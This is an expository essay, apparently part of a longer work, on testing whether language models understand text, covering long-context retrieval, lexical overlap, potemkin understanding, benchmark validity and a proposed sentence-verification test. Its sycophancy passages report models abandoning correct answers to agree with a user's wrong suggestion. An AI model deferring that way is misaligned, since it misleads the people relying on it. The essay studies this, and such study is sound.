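Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed almost all the words shared by the question and the sentence that answers it. For example, they hid in a long text a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and asked which character had been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and use that fact to link the sentence to the question, without relying on a matching word.

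GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts, so it had the necessary knowledge, but its score fell to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Of the 22 models on Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* results page, last updated in July 2025, 18 scored less than half as well at that length as in short texts.

Length alone doesn't explain the drop. When Modarressi and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B questions that shared words with the hidden sentence, it got 98.5% right at 32,000 tokens, compared with 56.2% without shared words. The questions without shared words also require an extra inference, which could account for part of the gap, but models make that inference easily when the text is short. The researchers think the attention mechanism is worse at locating the relevant sentence in a long text when no words match.

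*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the same contrast in small models. As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa, but only from 85.2% to 75.4% on an ordinary question-answering test. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how a model handles positions in the text, raised the score of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 36.7% to 56.5% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the relevant sentence rather than understanding it. People have the same difficulty to some extent, since a reader skimming a novel for "Dresden" could easily miss the opera house.

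A model may answer correctly without relying on the right sentence. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted NoLiMa so that models also had to cite the lines that supported their answers. In one item, models read that Stuart is vegan and must name who cannot eat brandade, a dish that contains fish. When an answer depended on two sentences, models often cited incomplete evidence. When the text contradicted what a model had learned in training, the model more often gave a correct answer without the right citation.

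### Word-level effects inside the model

Researchers can also test whether a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from text, rely on wording. If they capture meaning, a sentence's representation should be closer to that of its paraphrase than to that of a sentence that shares its words but means something else.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with sets of three sentences. The complaint about the water bill would give a set like this:

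- Original: The water bill doubled after the plumber came.
- Paraphrase: Since the plumber's visit we pay twice as much for water.
- Meaning change: The water bill doubled before the plumber came.

A model passes if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its representation of the sentence with a changed meaning. Random representations would pass a third of the time.

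The researchers ran the test at every layer of several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Shared words misled the models throughout, though less in the later layers. Even models trained specifically to compare meanings had trouble when a sentence kept its main objects and changed only a property or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The doctor and actor example from HANS, seven years earlier, involved a similar change.

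The exact words were hardest to recover in the middle layers, where shared words also caused the most errors. A representation can apparently lose much of its surface form before it captures the meaning well, so a model may not replace words with meaning gradually from layer to layer.

This test is not direct evidence about a model's answers. The researchers compressed each sentence into a single list of numbers, usually by averaging over its tokens, and an average can obscure a distinction that the model can still use when it writes. The problem does affect software that compares texts using such representations. BERTScore is a popular measure meant to reward similar meaning instead of matching words, but in 64% of cases it scored a word-sharing text that was not a summary at least as high as the real summary. Replacing n-gram counts with BERTScore therefore does not remove the influence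 of word overlap.

### Familiar wording from the training text

A model may also do better on a question because its wording resembles the training text, even if the model never repeats that text. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, measured this for two OLMo and two Pythia models, whose training data are public. They split each test item into runs of seven tokens, ranked each run by how often it occurred in the training data, and averaged the ranks. Models were generally more accurate on items with more common wording, with differences of up to 20% on a test of everyday physical knowledge.

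Familiar items might be easier, so the researchers also reworded the same items, replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. On three of four tests that draw on general knowledge or context, accuracy fell by 16% to 28% of its original value. On the fourth test and on four grammar tests, it fell by 7% to 16%.

On COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, Pythia 6.9B's accuracy fell from 80% to 58%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 22 of its 30 points above chance.

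How much of the drop reflects shallow processing depends on whether the replacements kept the meaning. WordNet synonyms can be rare or slightly off in context, and people would presumably make more mistakes on such sentences too. Ruzzetti and colleagues checked the replacements partly with BERTScore, which is a weak check because a sentence with two replaced words still shares most of its wording with the original. They also used Llama 3.1 8B to compare a sample of sentences with their originals, and it labeled about 95% as having kept their meaning. If that is roughly right, changes in meaning explain only a small part of the drop.

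Measures of memorization would not detect this dependence. The researchers tried to use standard signs of memorization, including how well a model could complete items verbatim, to predict which items it would answer correctly. The predictions were about as accurate as always guessing that the model would be right.

### Which effects shrink in stronger models

The word-matching shortcut has weakened with scale, which is the finding in the title of *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022). Retrieval without shared words has also improved. The *NoLiMa* page includes a harder version of the test, limited to the ten most difficult combinations of question and hidden sentence:

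| Model | Short texts | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 90.7% | 38.5% |
| o1 | 99.9% | 92.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 73.9% | 58.6% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 94.4% | 58.5% |

The problem has almost disappeared in short texts. In long texts, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the older models but still missed about two in five questions. The comparison may slightly overstate the newer models' improvement, because the researchers chose the hardest items based on earlier models' results.

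These models are now more than a year old, and leading models have improved a great deal since, but long texts remained a problem in 2026. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on a range of long-text tasks. When it raised the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million, overall scores fell by 24.3% on average and by 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, whose score fell least. The tests do not separate questions that share words with the text from those that don't, so we can't tell how much of the decline comes from the lack of shared words.

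The evidence that other effects shrink with size is mixed. In the sentence-pattern experiment, OLMo-2's score on paraphrases from the right topic rose from 53% with 1 billion parameters to 84% with 13 billion. But switching to another topic's pattern lowered the two models' scores by about the same amount, 51 and 54 points. Synonyms hurt Pythia 6.9B slightly more than Pythia 2.8B on the three tests with the largest drops. All of these models are small by current standards, so neither trend may hold for the strongest models. Researchers study small open models because this work often requires access to the training data or the model's internal layers.

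### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A model can also explain a concept well in its own words and then fail to apply it. When asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, GPT-4o explained clearly that alternate lines rhyme. It then filled in a missing word in a poem with that scheme and chose one that did not rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

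Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this failure after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. Their argument starts with exams. No exam can cover every possible haiku, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

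To state this exactly, let an interpretation f be a rule that labels every example of a concept as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct rule. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if

any human interpretation f that agrees with f* on all of S is equal to f*.

A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on S but not everywhere. An exam built for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if the model can't misunderstand the concept in ways that people never would.

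The researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, and they failed 40% of the time both when generating an example and when editing one. When judging whether an example was valid, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing.

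In a further test, a model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged its own work in a separate conversation. Here are some of the results, with the scaled figures converted back to plain error rates:

| Model | Misjudged examples | Failed to generate | Failed to edit | Contradicted itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
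| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

Rates of self-contradiction, in the last column, vary most. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, and neither did OpenAI's o3-mini (1.5%), which did not take the tests in the other three columns. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the others at using concepts overall, and it was among the worst at editing. By early 2025, reasoning models seem to have largely overcome self-contradiction, but not the other failures. A model that doesn't contradict itself can still be wrong, because it may apply the same mistaken rule each time.

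The argument's weakest point is its use of definitions as keystones. People can recite definitions they don't understand, which is why teachers also ask for examples. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a definition may not be enough, and they tried adding several correctly judged examples to the keystone. This only modestly improved their predictions of whether a model would get the next ten examples right, so the gap is not entirely due to definitions being too easy.

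Another objection is that the tasks may be too hard for people as well. The researchers answer with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Examples can't show how often people would fail, so failure rates for people who had defined the concept correctly would be a better answer. Some of the material is also open to disagreement. For the psychological biases, experts labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a model that disagrees with one of these labels has not necessarily misunderstood the bias.

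Even if the true rates are lower, the finding still matters for using word overlap as evidence of understanding. GPT-4o defined ABAB rhyme in new words, which would satisfy most teachers who asked for an answer "in your own words", but it failed the first time it had to apply the definition.

### The thesaurus rewriter

ELIZA could avoid a user's words without understanding them, and a program could even paraphrase them without understanding. For example, a program that replaces each noun and verb with a thesaurus entry might turn "The water bill doubled after the plumber came" into "The liquid beak duplicated after the pipe-fitter arrived". The two sentences share no 3-grams, so the overlap rate is zero.

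The word "beak" reveals the program's shallow processing, but a better thesaurus could prevent that mistake. If it listed "water bill" as a single entry, the program might print "The utility charge duplicated after the pipe-fitter arrived", which is a passable paraphrase. The program would still have none of the four abilities that make up understanding here. For example, if the user changed "after" to "before", it would copy the new word but would not infer that the plumber could no longer have caused the increase.

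Ruzzetti and colleagues replaced words using WordNet, and students who patchwrite sometimes swap in synonyms by hand. This works even when the writer doesn't understand the sentence. Someone who doesn't know that "The notes were sour because the seam split" is about a bagpipe can still turn it into "The tones were acid because the join tore".

When "bill" means an invoice, a language model usually paraphrases it as "charge" rather than "beak", which requires using the context. A correct paraphrase is therefore some evidence of understanding, but a reader has to compare the meanings to tell whether it is correct, and the overlap rate doesn't help with that. A low rate can even result from damage to the model, as when Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase Nabokov after researchers disabled some of its copying heads.

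The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. If weak and strong models repeat their users' words equally often, they also avoid repeating them equally often, so neither high nor low overlap is evidence of how well a model understands. An examiner who ranked replies by how few of the user's words they contained would place "The liquid beak duplicated after the pipe-fitter arrived" above the advice to close every tap and look at the meter.

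## What a valid test of understanding needs

A test of understanding needs what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test that favoured replies with few of the user's words would lack construct validity because it would measure something other than understanding, perhaps the size of the model's vocabulary.

A measure such as overlap rate can give consistent scores without being valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. A benchmark can produce the same score every time and still leave out much of the ability it is named after.

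### What reviews find about benchmarks

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

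Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that Hao and colleagues used to study restatement, as their worked example. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but its makers say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. You can't tell from a wrong answer which of the two failed, so a low score is weak evidence that a model misunderstood the questions.

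Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether the results fit the abilities the benchmarks are labeled as testing. If the labels fit, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order (convergent validity), and a reasoning benchmark should agree less closely with a knowledge benchmark (discriminant validity). Rankings often agreed as closely between benchmarks for different abilities as between benchmarks for the same ability. On a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared ability did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

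One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Across the 53 models tested, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

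Understanding is hard to test partly because some models are better than others at nearly everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers often end up measuring a model's size when they use methods developed for people to extract underlying abilities from benchmark scores. A test of understanding could also end up measuring size. One safeguard is to compare a single model's scores on different kinds of item, since its size is the same for all of them.

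Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends working out how an ability relates to simpler tasks and to other abilities before writing any test questions. Otherwise the questions may miss part of the ability, a fault called construct underrepresentation. Freiesleben considers it too demanding, for language models at present, to call a test valid only if the ability exists inside the model and causes the scores. Defining understanding as four abilities fits Freiesleben's less strict view, because the definition doesn't assume that one thing inside the model produces all four.

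### Errors a test has to rule out

A model can get the right answer by matching words, as BERT often did on MNLI, so a valid test has to vary wording and meaning independently. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) takes some of its sentence pairs from PAWS, a dataset designed so that shared words don't reliably indicate shared meaning.

A model can also have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions unpublished and testing for leaks. Another solution is to generate new problems from templates, as *EngTrace* (2025) does for engineering. But every problem from one template has the same wording, so a model could recognise it and reproduce a memorised method. The researchers therefore paraphrased the problems too, and found no reliable change in accuracy on 275 pairs. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cites research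 on other benchmarks in which paraphrased questions significantly lowered models' scores but left their ranking largely unchanged. Familiar wording may therefore inflate every model's score without changing which model scores best.

Restating a text correctly is only part of understanding it. Royer and colleagues saw an advantage in their sentence test requiring no inference, because its scores would then depend less on general ability. That makes sense for a test of reading, but a test of understanding should also cover drawing inferences and acting correctly, which are two of the four abilities. GPT-4o defined a rhyme scheme well and then failed to use it, a failure that a test without these abilities could miss.

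Ignorance and deference can produce the same wrong answer, as when chatbots discussed Donne's poem as Plath's. To separate the two, testers have to ask each question both neutrally and with the user's opinion attached, keeping everything else the same. This is easy to get wrong. Results from the SycEval benchmark had shown more deference when users object before the model answers than when they object afterwards. But in its two mildest kinds of objection, only the early version named an answer for the model to adopt. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) added a late version that also named an answer. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

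Even a casual mention of an answer has an effect. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, tested seven open models on questions in six African languages. After a model had answered correctly, they brought up a wrong option, either as a possible answer or as the correct one, and sometimes told the model to verify independently. These are the shares of replies that then chose the wrong option:

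| Wrong option presented as | No instruction to verify | Instruction to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A possible answer | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| The correct answer | 74.7% | 67.0% |

A neutral question therefore can't mention a particular answer, and an instruction to verify also changes the results. Calling the option correct added between 20.1 and 42.5 points, depending on which of three phrasings was used, so a test needs more than one phrasing of the user's opinion.

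Comparisons between models and people are misleading when the people get more help. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

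Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, reduce this problem by generating the experiment for people and the prompt for models from the same specification. They converted 258 experiments, mostly on common-sense reasoning, and gave them to 50 models. On the text experiments, the best fit between a model's average answers and people's was an R² of 0.59, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human sample. This measures how closely models resemble people, and many of the questions have no right answer, but the same method would work for a comprehension test.

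The scoring itself can reward shared words. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state", which would score 0% on word overlap with the reference answer "Poland", and uses a language model as the judge instead.

Scores based on internal representations can have the opposite fault. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), four models all scored between 99.1% and 99.5% for similarity to reference summaries, although their answers shared few words with those summaries. The paper presents this as evidence of robust paraphrasing. That may be right, but a measure that gives all four models about 99% can hardly separate good answers from bad ones. Any automatic judge should first pass a test of whether it can tell paraphrases from changes in meaning.

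### A sentence test for models

The Sentence Verification Technique is a good starting point, but it needs changes for a language model, which always has the text in view and can tell originals from distractors by matching words. A few originals and distractors are worth keeping to check that the model has followed the instructions, but they should not count toward the score.

Using only Royer's paraphrases and meaning changes would leave a loophole. If every paraphrase shared few words with the passage and every meaning change shared most of them, a program could get full marks by answering "same meaning" whenever few words matched. Writing two versions of each kind closes the loophole. For the sentence "The water bill doubled after the plumber came", they could be:

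| Test sentence | Same meaning? | Overlap rate (n = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plumber came before the water bill doubled. | yes | 50% |
| The plumber came after the water bill doubled. | no | 50% |
| Since the plumber's visit we pay twice as much for water. | yes | 0% |
| Until the plumber's visit we paid twice as much for water. | no | 0% |

No rule based on the overlap rate can separate the true sentence from the false one in either pair.

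A full test could then work like this:

1. Write 100 new passages of about twelve sentences on everyday subjects, and don't publish them.
2. Pick two sentences from each passage and write the four versions of each. This gives 200 items of each kind.
3. Have several people judge whether each version means the same as the original, and drop those they disagree about.
4. Show the model a passage and one test sentence at a time, in a new conversation, and ask whether the passage says the same thing in any words.
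5. Ask again with the user's opinion attached, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, in several phrasings.
6. For each passage, ask one question that requires an inference and one about what someone should do. Then change a word in the passage that ought to change the answers, and ask both again.
7. Give the same material to people who have seen the same instructions and examples and can look back at the passage.

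The third step matters because few paraphrases are perfect. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) calls the assumption that paraphrases have identical meanings common but flawed. Royer's sentence about the snowdrift was one doubtful case. If careful people disagree about an item, a model's answer to it is poor evidence for or against understanding.

The sixth step covers the abilities that the sentence items leave out. Suppose a model reads the passage about the water bill and suggests calling the plumber back about a leak. If "after" is then changed to "before" in the passage, the model should look for another cause. If it gives the same advice, it has missed the change, however well it words the advice.

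Testers should also separate misunderstanding from trouble with the answer format. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a base model (one without chatbot training) that can't answer a test question in the required form but may still assign a higher probability to the right completion. Allowing a second attempt, as Bean and colleagues suggest for strict formats, would catch some of these cases.

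### Scores for two invented systems

Suppose systems A and B answer the items with the most misleading wording: paraphrases that share no 3-grams with the passage, and altered versions that share many but change its meaning. A "same meaning" answer is a hit for a paraphrase and a false alarm for an altered version.

| System | Paraphrases called "same" | Meaning changes called "same" | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
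| A | 30% | 70% | −1.05 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |

The calculations are

A: z(0.30) − z(0.70) = −0.524 − 0.524 ≈ −1.05

B: z(0.90) − z(0.10) = 1.282 + 1.282 ≈ 2.56

A scores clearly below chance, so it is probably following the shared words. With 200 items of each kind, the margin of error would be about ±0.3 if the items are independent.

The test needs all four kinds of item. If A goes by wording alone, it will say "same" to 70% of the paraphrases that share many words with the passage, and to 30% of the meaning changes that share few. Its d′ on those items would be +1.05, so anyone who used only them would conclude that A understood something. Over the whole test, A says "same" to half the paraphrases and half the meaning changes, so its d′ is 0.

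The d′ score also helps interpret answers to questions that include the user's opinion. Suppose the user always writes "I think it means the same", and B now says "same" to 98% of paraphrases and 32% of meaning changes. B makes about three times as many mistakes on meaning changes as before, but its d′ is still about 2.5. It can tell the two kinds of sentence apart almost as well as before, and is mainly more likely to agree. If B agreed with the user every time, its d′ would be 0 and the test would no longer detect its ability, so the test also needs the neutral questions.

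Strong models may get every item right, and d′ can't be calculated then because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. A common fix is to count half an error for each kind of item, which limits d′ to about 5.6 with 200 items of each kind. If several models reach that limit, the test is too easy to tell them apart and needs longer passages or less obvious changes of meaning.

Counting repeated words in ordinary replies might not distinguish A from B. Suppose a user writes, "The water bill doubled before the plumber came. Who should I call?" A replies, "If the water bill doubled before the plumber came, the plumber probably caused it." B replies, "If the water bill doubled before the plumber came, the plumber didn't cause it." Each reply has twelve 3-grams, six of them from the user, so both have an overlap rate of 50%. Their overlap rates could match over thousands of replies even if the systems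 differ in d′, which depends on how well they judge meaning rather than how often they reuse the user's words.

### Requiring and forbidding the user's words

The sentence test can separate strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't directly test whether repeating the user's wording indicates how well a model understands. To test that, researchers could give the same models the same questions under three different instructions. The first would require the model to repeat the user's main sentence word for word. The second would forbid copying three or more consecutive words from the user's message, which would still allow terms like "plumber" or "water bill". The third would leave the wording free.

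After each answer, the researchers would ask a follow-up question with no rule about wording. This would measure transfer, the model's ability to apply what it has understood to a new case. For the water bill, the new case might be a heating cost that rose after a landlord replaced the boiler, described in quite different words.

The free condition would give the likelihood ratio. Researchers would count how often weak and strong models, as classified by d′, repeat their users' words when given no instructions about repetition. They should also count how often each group repeats them when this is forbidden, because step (3) of the inference is most plausible when models have to use their own words.

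Comparing the three conditions answers a different question, whether repetition itself helps or harms. Weak models might repeat more without the repetition doing any damage. Here is how one could read the main patterns:

| Result | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy and transfer are equal in all conditions | Repeating the user's words makes little difference to understanding |
| Both are highest when repetition is required | Repetition helps the model use the question, as restating it seemed to do in reasoning traces |
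| Both are highest when repetition is forbidden | The model had been copying when it could have been working out an answer |
| Requiring repetition raises accuracy but not transfer | Repetition helps with this question but doesn't improve what the model can apply elsewhere |
| Both are lowest when repetition is forbidden | Either repetition was useful or the ban was a burden |

Banning the user's phrases introduces a serious confound because the model has to find the answer while also keeping track of which phrases it may not use. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) found that more demanding ways of testing the same ability gave lower scores on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar. The difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. The ban would therefore probably lower weak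 models' scores the most, even if repetition had nothing to do with understanding.

A fourth condition could estimate how much accuracy falls just from having to avoid certain phrases. It would forbid an equal number of useful phrases that the user had not written, such as "close every tap" and "look at the meter". Suppose accuracy is 80% with free wording, 68% without the user's phrases and 70% without the other phrases. Then about ten of the twelve lost points come from avoiding phrases in general, and only two from avoiding the user's phrases in particular. With 1,000 questions in each condition, treated as independent samples, a two-point gap is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

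Researchers could also let the model answer freely and then ask it to reword the answer without the user's phrases. The first answer would show whether the model can solve the problem, and the second would show whether it can paraphrase the solution. This mostly separates the two abilities, but it no longer tests whether copying affects how the model reaches an answer.

### What internal evidence can add

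Internal evidence is most useful for explaining failures. Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside a model the most direct way to tell whether it failed for a reason other than lacking the ability. Their example is small models trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Such a model can develop a general method but still get new problems wrong because memorized answers interfere with it, so from its answers alone it looks like a model that never learned the method.

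Sometimes a researcher needs only the model's probabilities. Asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence tests its grammar but also its ability to answer questions about grammar. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences avoids this extra demand, and Millière and Rathkopf report that it often gives better results.

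*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examined the layer-by-layer predictions of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 677 pairs of problems that differed in wording but not in meaning. When a model's answers to the two versions differed, its predictions diverged at an earlier layer than when the answers agreed. In Mistral-7B, they diverged at about the ninth of 32 layers on average. Researchers can use a finding like this to decide where to look for the cause of a wording effect, which they could not do from a list of wrong answers.

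Ablation could test how a model gets its right answers. If disabling the heads that carry word meanings in Llama-2-7b lowered the model's d′ on the sentence test but left it able to copy the sentences, that would be good evidence that its judgments had depended on meaning. The evidence would be stronger if disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

Finding a representation of meaning in a model is weaker evidence of understanding than showing that the model uses it. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature from a network even when it contributes little to what the network does. The mechanisms found so far are also narrow. Freiesleben mentions some for places such as Paris, for the Golden Gate Bridge and for addition, but these fall far short of explaining how a model follows a passage about a water bill.

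Internal evidence can't replace behavioural tests either. Researchers label certain heads "concept heads" because of what the model does with and without them, so they need a good behavioural test to know what they have found. Collecting internal evidence also requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders for their leading models.

### Shortcuts and human limits

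One objection to any behavioural test is that a system can always pass it by some shortcut. Because a test has a finite number of questions, a large enough table of stored answers could cover them all.

Fresh questions make it much harder to pass with stored answers, as they do for LOOK-UP and its table of falling distances. A table for adding every ordered pair of six-digit numbers would need 810 billion entries and would still lack answers for seven-digit numbers. Testers can make stored answers similarly impractical in a comprehension test by drawing new items at random from a very large set. If a model answers 300 such items and gets them all right, we can be 95% confident that it would get fewer than 1% of the items in the set wrong.

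The objection still has some force against the phrase "of that kind". As Mancoridis and colleagues argued with potemkin understanding, a model may go wrong where no person would, so testers need a wider range of items than an exam for people would include. No test can rule out every shortcut. But if a supposed shortcut handled new wordings, changed meanings, inferences and decisions as well as a competent person does, it would be odd to keep calling it a shortcut. Searle would still deny that the system understood anything, however the test was changed.

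The other objection is that tests made for people assume human limits. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns that such tests can make AI systems look more or less capable than they are. A test of exact recall would overrate a model that has the passage in its prompt. A test may also underrate a model that fails because it lacks a skill people hardly notice they are using.

Letter puzzles led to a dispute of this second kind. Researchers had found that models could match people at problems such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Other researchers rearranged the alphabet and the models did worse, which looked like a lack of general ability. The first group replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did badly without a tool. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet and may find the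 counting easy.

Millière and Rathkopf propose using human abilities as a starting point and adapting the test as researchers learn more about the system. Animal researchers already do this. An animal that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may not recognise itself, or it may not care about the mark. Testers can adapt the sentence test in the same way. If a model fails items about the order of events, they can check whether it handles "before" and "after" in short sentences, and then whether it can find the relevant sentence in the passage.
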